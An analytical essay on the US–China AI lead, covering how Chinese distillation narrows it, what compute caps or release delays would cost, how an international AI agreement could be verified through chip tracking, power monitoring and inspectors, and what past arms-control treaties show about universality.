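ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the United States. It prefers to call this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to face less wind. A follower can read published research, steal secrets, and wait a few months to buy the same training environments and datasets for far less. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lead because American companies often keep their best models internal before releasing them. These adjustments don't fit neatly with the estimate that compute alone should give a thirteen-month lead, since a true lead of nine months plus more than 6.5 months of drafting comes to over fifteen.

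Developers have clearly used distillation on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It also describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates in the article that the gap between American and Chinese models could almost double without distillation. CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model, others can copy from that developer.

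How much this copying contributes is less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed to be very mixed. Chan testified to a House committee that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent and did not fully explain China's progress.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to get training started, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It says China has plenty of experts who could write the starting data, and that Chinese laboratories copy mainly because it is cheaper. If so, cutting off access to American models would raise Chinese costs more than it slowed Chinese progress. This argument has limits, because money and staff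 are also scarce, and a laboratory that has to pay for expert data can't spend the same money on chips.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake. If ByteDance keeps pace with rivals that still distil, the six-month estimate is probably too high.

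### What each kind of slowdown would use up

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think, perhaps without an agreement with China. It considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits laboratories' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, laboratories keep building models but hold back the finished ones for longer.

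It expects restrictions on inputs to cost a sizeable part of the lead but probably not all of it. For compute, the Institute for Progress's figures show why. The table applies them to larger and larger American cuts, assuming that China's compute stays the same:

| American compute relative to China's | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying saves 6.5 months | Lead if copying closes half the gap |
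|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

If American laboratories gave up half their compute, they would still be more than three months ahead under either assumption about copying. The last column is probably more realistic for deep cuts, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to copy. These rough estimates show where the lead would eventually settle, not how quickly it would shrink.

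A cap on American compute could also increase China's share of compute. 80,000 Hours notes that American customers currently buy the chips that don't go to China, because demand exceeds supply. If a cap reduced that demand, Nvidia would have more reason to press for sales to China. A government that adopted the cap would therefore also have to maintain its export controls.

Waiting longer to release a model may not reduce the American lead. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January. If it releases the model immediately, a Chinese developer that relies on copying will match it about seven months later, in August. If the laboratory waits until July, the copying also starts six months later, and the Chinese developer might not match the model until the following February. The gap between the release and the Chinese match would still be seven months, but the laboratory would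 have had the model for thirteen.

If copying made no difference, the Chinese developer would still match the model in August. The American laboratory would have lost most of its commercial head start, but its real lead would still be seven months. ChinaTalk therefore has good reason to expect release delays to sustain the real lead and perhaps widen it. Delays could shorten that lead mainly indirectly, by reducing the laboratory's sales and therefore the number of chips it can buy.

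ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose revenue under an unmatched limit but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But that figure covers only present earnings, and customers would have more reason to switch if the best American models stayed unreleased for half a year.

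Drafting also affects the risk of catastrophe, because the remaining race is less dangerous if an American slowdown holds China back as well. If this reduced the risk with one country racing from 8% to 6% in the worked example, unilateral restraint would be worthwhile as long as D was below about 4.3, nearly twice the earlier figure.

American laboratories are meanwhile trying to stop the copying that makes this possible by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for organised distillation. Anthropic says this has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, the American lead may grow towards 13 months, but China will also depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown will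 do less to slow China. Adding the full benefit of stopping distillation to the full benefit of drafting therefore counts some of the same months twice.

### What could make the lead disappear sooner

The published estimates can't include a Chinese project that nobody outside China knows about. Qian found that many people are still shocked by DeepSeek's sudden success and worry that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, which makes a large hidden lead less likely today. But if the Chinese government expected the United States to pause, it might order the laboratories to hold their models back.

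A secret project would still need chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says American officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and notes that DeepSeek's report does not identify the chips used. China may therefore have somewhat more compute than estimated. By the calculation above, doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead by about three months. The chance of hiding a project that large depends on verification.

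China might also find ways to do much more with the chips it has, as DeepSeek did with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that such gains are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that learned immediately how a rival's new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival moved further ahead. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't simply copy what others have learned. ChinaTalk agrees with Anthropic that the laboratories with more compute will usually find more of the efficiency gains.

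This answer is good as long as the American laboratories keep working. During a pause they would not move further ahead, so the three months would only delay China's arrival. Stopping their experiments would also reduce their advantage in finding new methods. The answer is therefore a much better argument for a moderate cap on compute than for a full halt.

A long slowdown would give China time to improve its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up but still faces major bottlenecks. For example, Huawei's system for linking chips reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. A delay of a few months would change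 little, but the present ratio would be a poor guide to the balance after a decade.

AI-automated research is the hardest of these problems to quantify. The estimates rely on the past relationship between compute and progress, which could change once models do most of the work of building their successors. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to matter more at that point. But according to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. American laboratories can hide their models' reasoning, but distillers can still learn from the code the models write and the steps they take, because customers can see both.

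Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help build the next one. This rule would apply to this kind of research. One wait would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, even if American progress stopped completely during it. Three in a row would take six to nine months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models, and the United States would still have far more chips on which to run AI researchers once each wait ended. But as the newest models do more of the research, each wait would come closer to stopping it completely, and an American government would sooner have to choose whether to drop the rule or risk losing the lead.

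## Whether each side could tell that the other was complying

A government that limits its AI capabilities only if its rival does the same needs to discover a breach while it can still respond. In the worked example about unmatched limits, a country had to be at least 65% sure that its rival would comply when G and D were both 5. The calculation behind that figure shows how monitoring could help.

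### How much doubt a country could accept

Suppose both countries have adopted the same limit, and let q be the chance that the rival is secretly racing. A country can expect:

- −12.6q − 2(1 − q), which equals −2 − 10.6q, if it keeps to the limit
- −10q − 3.4(1 − q), which equals −3.4 − 6.6q, if it races

Keeping to the limit is better when 4q is less than 1.4, so q has to be below 35%.

Monitoring can help by lowering q. Suppose a country starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and that inspectors would detect cheating with probability p and never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, q falls to (1 − p)/(2 − p). This is below 35% when p exceeds about 46%, so even inspectors who missed half of all cheating would be good enough.

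Early detection also lowers D, because a country that discovers a breach sooner can start racing again before it has fallen far behind. With G still at 5, the highest acceptable q is 1.4/(0.92D − 0.6):

| D | Highest acceptable chance that the rival is secretly racing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 2.5 | 82% |
| 2 | Any |

If D grows steadily with the time a breach goes unnoticed, halving that time raises the limit from 35% to 82%. If the rival's monitoring improves equally, G also falls to 2.5 and the limit rises to about 93%. These figures are based on fixed chances of catastrophe, which is a simplification because discovering a breach could turn a secret race into an open one.

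### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms mainly because inspectors would learn too much. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain the rarity of agreements, they argue, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere.

In their model, state B might secretly arm and state A watches it. In each round, an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ. Let S be the value that an agreement creates by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and let W be how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, A can persuade B to comply if

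[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k

The left side is what B can expect to lose if cheating ends the agreement, and the right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. If λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1, A needs at least a 37.5% chance of noticing a failed attempt when W is 30, and at least a 75% chance when W is 45.

B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but they may learn where its forces are weak. If they learn enough, A would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to honour the agreement. So B has to be open enough for A to catch cheating, but not so open that A is tempted to exploit what it sees. When no level of openness meets both requirements, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections showed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

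Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count.

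Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in Cold War negotiations. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. The evidence is mostly about whether states will adopt a limit, since a state can refuse inspectors without breaking a promise.

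### Telling a forbidden activity from a permitted one

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain which technologies make it hardest to verify compliance without exposing secrets. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and the second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely, and if the technology is widely embedded, closer inspection exposes more secrets.

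They classified 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods as the technology changed, which gave 29 cases:

| Are the uses easy to tell apart? | Is the technology deeply embedded? | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | 16, including 3 where victors imposed limits on defeated states |
| No | No | 6 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 1, with no system of verification |

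Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the "dead zone". The exception in that row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

The history of long-range rockets shows how a technology can become easier to limit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Because space rockets and missiles used similar launch pads, the United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and space rockets looked different from them, so the United States dropped its demand and the two countries agreed on limits. Civilian and military nuclear technology remained hard to tell apart, but states accepted inspectors because inspecting a power reactor reveals little about a country's armed forces.

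The pattern is strong, although Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves and counted even weak agreements. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, where efforts to control it would face "insurmountable challenges".

That forecast concerns military uses of AI and is less convincing for a cap on training. A cap would forbid any oversized training run, whether an army or an online shop ordered it, so inspectors would not need to know the run's purpose. They would still have to distinguish training from the everyday running of permitted models. The forecast also goes beyond the data, which leave out technologies that only improve other weapons.

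The second variable is harder to get around because AI is already deeply embedded. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A cap on frontier training probably belongs in the second row of the table as long as such training needs a large and visible cluster. In the cases in that row, states usually relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go.

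Inspections also pose a risk for AI that they did not pose for missiles. A foreign inspector who learned how an American laboratory trains its models could help China close the gap without breaking the agreement. China would have its own reasons to refuse inspections, which Coe and Vaynman expect to be riskier for closed states and for sites with military roles. Better instruments may not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that helps a state monitor a rival's compliance can also help it gain a military advantage.

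### Counting chips and finding them

Chips are the easiest thing to check because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose that inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. Governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today, but they do not assess the legal and political obstacles. China's own chip factories would have to accept the same tracking.

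Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would reduce the number with no known owner to around a million, or about 5% of the world's supply. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

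Researchers can already make a useful count of chips from public information, but it does not show where most of the chips are or what they are being used for. Some chips could report their location. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an American bill that would require advanced chips to do this to prevent smuggling. China would presumably want assurance that an American-made chip reported its location accurately.

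### Watching the power supply

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts day and night. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones.

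Satellites can already detect large data centres without permission from the state being observed. Electricity records could also help where utilities cooperate, because data centres draw power steadily while most businesses use less at night. However, cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily and could be mistaken for data centres. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts.

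Power use shows that a large computing site exists and roughly how heavily it is used, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far its operators have enriched the uranium. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that a computation leaves no such physical trace, so someone has to record it as it happens. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe several ways to do this. Combined, they could work as follows:

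1. The developer declares each large computation, including the code, data and model involved.
2. The chips log their own activity, or devices that both governments have vetted record the data passing between them.
3. A small cluster that both governments trust repeats parts of the declared work and compares the results.
4. Power meters and other sensors help inspectors check that the declared work adds up to everything the site's chips did.

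Verification methods that depend on chips and attached devices would reveal an oversized training run at a declared site without giving inspectors the model itself, but they do not work reliably yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these methods until researchers improve them substantially. Their analysis covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

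Ammann helped design a more ambitious version, in which a secure processor beside each chip would block forbidden computations. Governments could jointly update its rules, and tampering would disable the chip. A cryptographic proof could in principle show compliance without revealing anything else, but such proofs still require too much computation for most AI work. Scher and colleagues suggest a cruder method: restricting the connections between chips so that the chips can run existing models but are unsuited to large-scale training.

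### Putting inspectors on site

Inspectors can do useful work long before the recording devices are ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and gates highly feasible, and estimate that it could be ready in under two years. These sites already have fences and cameras, and the START nuclear treaty is a precedent. Indoor cameras could show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips.

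None of this shows what a running chip is computing, but inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a whole site as the fallback when other checks leave doubts. A complete halt would therefore be much easier to verify than a cap that let the same chips keep running for customers, though a government would give up far more under a halt.

Inspectors also need to find undeclared sites. Interviews with staff and rewards for whistleblowers could help, and Baker and colleagues think these methods could begin with relatively little preparation. They caution that the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Informers might be much less likely to expose a hidden project with fifty carefully chosen engineers than one with five thousand.

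### Small sites and cheaper training

Inspectors enforcing a lower ceiling must be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would forbid training above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table gives their descriptions of sites and how long each site would take to reach three possible ceilings, assuming that its chips run at 40% of their theoretical top speed.

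| Size in H100s | How it looks if nobody hides it | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Has chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Has unusually heavy cooling for its size | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal even with effort | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

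Satellites would be fairly good at enforcing the highest ceiling but nearly useless for MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴, which a site the size of a small office building could exceed in a month. This helps explain why MIRI's monitoring rule covers such small clusters.

A state that deliberately hid its chips could evade detection better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A developer might also spread a run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. MIRI is defending its own treaty, but the two conclusions are compatible, because coordinating many sites creates traces that a single disguised warehouse might avoid.

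Hiding a data center under the sea is less practical than it sounds. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined an undersea training run on 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat. Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and nobody can reseat a cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Only 20 to 30 ships may be able to lay the power cables, so observers could spot the construction. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely hiding places.

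Algorithmic progress will make hidden sites more useful. If the trend MIRI cites continues, a model that needs a 100,000-chip site today would need a 1,000-chip site in about four years, or sooner with better chips. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training, which a limit on training runs would not cover.

Governments could slow this by restricting research, but research is harder to observe than a power station. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some for secret projects and others for declared laboratories or chips. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so the list offers candidates for testing but isn't evidence that they work.

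Governments would gain some protection against secret projects by tracking every new chip from the start of an agreement. A secret project would then be limited to the chips it had already hidden. It could improve its methods, but it couldn't easily add to or replace its hardware.

### Warning each other instead of stopping

Daley, a Canadian professor writing in War on the Rocks, suggests that Washington and Beijing could begin with a weaker bargain that would let both keep building models as powerful as they liked. Each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. A joint technical body would compare records from the chips with inventories and ask for access if something didn't match.

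Daley thinks this could suit both governments if neither expects a small lead to become permanent and both fear surprise more than they value secrecy. It would not suit a leading country that believed finishing first would settle the contest, since warnings would give its rival time to react. Judging by Trump's statements, the United States may currently be such a country.

The proposal drops the restriction, so in the worked example both countries would still be racing, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Governments would also still face the hardest part of verification, which is finding undeclared runs at hidden sites. But missing one would do a government less harm than under a cap, because it would not have stopped its own work. Governments might therefore accept weaker monitoring at first and learn from it whether a cap would be practical.

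The sides might also get stuck arguing over how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientific result showed how many inspections were enough. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

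Daley fears that AI would make such disputes harder to settle. A state that worries about spying will restrict what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis could detect more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data. He recommends that both sides test the monitoring tools together before negotiating, to measure how much cheating each tool detects and how much secret information it reveals.

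### How quickly a breach would have to come to light

Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by estimating a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can reliably predict when more training will produce a dangerous new ability. The American lead in AI can still provide a rough deadline.

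Suppose the United States halts frontier development with a seven-month lead, and China agrees to halt but secretly continues. Suppose also that after discovering the breach, the United States needs three months to decide on a response and get its laboratories working again. It would have to discover the breach within these times to restart before China drew level:

| China's secret pace, compared with normal progress | Time to draw level | Latest time for discovery |
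|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 months | 4 months |
| Half | 14 months | 11 months |
| A quarter | 28 months | 25 months |

The United States would have to discover a full-speed breach within one month to restart with three months of its lead intact. But a project hidden from satellites would probably be much slower, because it would have far fewer chips and no new American models to copy. If both countries had agreed to work at half speed and China secretly worked at full speed, the United States would have eleven months to discover the breach.

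The longer an agreement lasts, the more progress a slow secret project can make. Over a five-year pause, such a project could make up seven months by working at 12% of the normal pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies this problem using Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. It finds that even a slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as the agreement went on.

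China would have no lead to draw on while it waited for evidence of cheating. If it halted honestly and the United States secretly continued at full speed, the American lead would grow by a month for every month the cheating went undetected. China might therefore insist on quicker detection than the United States needed, even though American sites have more commercial secrets to protect.

Detecting a breach in time to stop a forbidden model from being finished is harder than detecting it in time to respond. Daley writes that a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". According to the earlier table, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁵ operations in a month, so inspectors would have to find it within weeks to stop the model. Reciprocity requires only that the other side learn of the breach early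 enough to resume its own development before it has lost too much.

Present methods could probably detect cheating within four months if it required a large new data centre, because the fastest one so far took about four months to build and satellites could watch the work. None of these studies gives a tested detection time for existing chips in a disguised building. To find those, an American or Chinese government would have to rely on informers and spies, whose success nobody can estimate in advance.

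## Whether past weapons agreements needed every state to join

Inspectors can only check states that let them in, so even excellent verification would not help against a country that never signed. People who insist on universality fear that one such country could undo a limit for everyone else. Governments negotiating past weapons agreements had the same worry. Some agreed that the rules would stop applying whenever an outsider joined a war, while others kept to the rules whatever outsiders did.

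### Rules that lapsed when an outsider joined the war

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard target, for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded when it hit soft targets, such as people, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database. Russia then proposed a conference on banning such weapons.

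The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, signed at St Petersburg in 1868, banned explosive and incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grammes, but only in wars among the states that signed it. The ban would "cease to be compulsory from the moment when" a state that had not signed joined either side. The United States never signed, so on this wording the ban stopped applying to the First World War when the United States entered in 1917, if not earlier.

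By then, changes in warfare were a bigger problem for the ban than the states that had not joined. Airmen were firing explosive and incendiary bullets at balloons and airships, a use the negotiators of 1868 had not had in mind. In 1923 a commission of jurists proposed allowing all states to use such bullets in air warfare, including those that had signed the declaration. The signatories had at least foreseen that science would change weapons, and had reserved the right to negotiate again when it did.

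The 1907 *Hague Convention IV*, on land warfare, was stricter, applying between its parties "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Under this general participation clause, a small state outside the convention could stop the rules from applying between great powers by joining their war. Serbia and Montenegro had signed the convention but not ratified it, and both were at war by August 1914. Read literally, the convention therefore did not apply even between Germany and France, which had both ratified it.

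The older 1899 convention might have applied instead, because Serbia and Montenegro had ratified it, but lawyers disagreed about whether it did. According to the notes to *The ICRC in the First World War* (2016), the Red Cross's journal published one interpretation in July 1917 and a revised one six months later. The historian Isabel Hull thinks the 1899 convention was in effect for the whole war.

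The 1906 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had a similar clause. Montenegro was not a party to it, so in strict law the convention could not apply in the war, as Toman points out in a commentary on a later treaty. But governments did not treat it as void. In early 1915 Germany and Britain each circulated an interpretation of its rules on captured medical staff, so they probably thought those rules still applied. Compliance may still have been poor, since the Red Cross received many complaints of violations.

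After the Second World War, German defendants at Nuremberg argued that the general participation clause had released them from the Hague rules. The tribunal said it did not need to decide the question, because by 1939 all civilised nations had recognised the rules as part of the customs of war.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions dropped the clause. Under the text reprinted in the casebook *Law of Non-International Armed Conflict*, states that have joined remain bound to one another even if another state in the conflict has not. The ILA Reporter describes the change as part of a move away from obligations based on reciprocity.

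These clauses concern compliance in wartime with rules that states had already adopted. They meant that no party had to fight an outsider under rules that the outsider ignored, but they also released parties from their duties to each other, which protected nobody from the outsider. Nearly every state has since joined the 1949 conventions, which have no such clause, so governments evidently did not need one to adopt rules of this kind.

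### How many states a treaty needs before it starts

Four modern treaties had very different minimum participation clauses, which decided when they took effect:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and any 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 |
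| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Any 40 states | December 1997 | March 1999 |

The 44 states named in the test-ban treaty had all taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia were among those that wanted a clause covering every state that might build a bomb. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions require consensus. Supporters then took the treaty, with the clause unchanged, to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

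By 2025 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed it, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

Requiring many states to ratify a treaty is risky even if each one is likely to do so. Suppose each required state has a 95% chance of ratifying and decides independently. The chance that all of them ratify is about 86% with three states, but only about 10% with 44. In practice the chance can be lower because governments watch each other, and if several wait for one another to ratify first, none of them will.

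Nuclear testing has not become widespread even though the treaty has not entered into force. Between its opening for signature and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear test explosions. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, although members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Stopping was easier for the main nuclear powers because they had already learned a great deal from testing. The United States alone had carried out more than 1,000 tests, so it gave up much less by stopping than a newcomer would have.

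### Putting pressure on states that stay out

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, when neither the United States nor Russia, which had by far the largest declared stockpiles, had ratified. The convention was then set to take effect six months later, whether or not those two countries joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention put pressure on states outside it. Members could not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and from 2000 the ban covered a second group of chemicals with more commercial uses. American chemical companies wanted their government to ratify, partly to avoid losing exports. A state that stayed out would also have no say in how the treaty's new inspectorate worked.

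Some American senators proposed that the United States should not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until Russia had ratified it. They also proposed waiting for a list of suspected chemical weapons states, including Libya, Syria and North Korea. The Senate removed both conditions, rejecting reciprocity and universality as requirements for joining, and approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect. Russia ratified it that November. However, the United States had already decided to destroy its own stockpile, so it was not giving up a weapon that it expected to need.

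By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, so it might not join even if Israel ratified.

Joining the chemical weapons ban did not guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, but international inspectors later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. CNAS still counts the ban among the most successful arms agreements because it thinks few agreements are free of violations and even partial success can reduce harm.

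### Unequal duties and a nearly universal treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as states that had to ratify it before it took effect. Two other nuclear powers, France and China, stayed out until 1992. The treaty lets all five keep their weapons, as long as they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections.

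About 190 states now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its unequal duties. Most of them had little prospect of building a bomb when they joined, and they were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The few that could have built one had to give up more. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, although India, Israel and Pakistan were still outside it.

Japan and India both had to decide whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while China had nuclear weapons and remained outside it. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976, but India refused, citing its unequal terms and India's own security. The United States had promised to protect Japan, while India had no equivalent guarantee. Pakistan said for many years that it would join only if India did.

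North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Korea and Japan remained in the treaty. Their decisions show that a treaty can survive when a member leaves and builds the forbidden weapon, even when its neighbours are able to do the same. Both are under American protection, however, so this does not show that a state without such an ally would tolerate a nuclear-armed outsider.

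### A mine ban without the largest military powers

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines first tried to get every state to agree. UN talks on conventional weapons required consensus, and the states that used mines most would accept only modest new limits, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, held a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban.

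In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. A member therefore cannot lay these mines even against an invader that uses them, whereas the St Petersburg Declaration would have released its parties from their obligations in a war with a state that had not joined.

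The ban took effect faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. It adds that for years even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using mines. The stigma the treaty attached to mines may have influenced them, but that effect is hard to separate from their own military reasons for using fewer.

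The five countries that have since left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines all joined it while Russia was outside, so they did not need Russia to join first. Poland ratified the treaty in 2012 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2016, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. It was therefore still carrying out its duties two years after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine.

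### Why the states near Russia left

Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Each took effect six months after notice, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026.

The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that the five governments cited the "security situation in our region". Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said that his country had to defend itself against a state with "very aggressive intentions" towards its neighbours, and pointed out that Russia had never accepted the ban. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reported that the Polish government also argued that obeying humanitarian limits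 while Russia grew more aggressive created a "dangerous military asymmetry".

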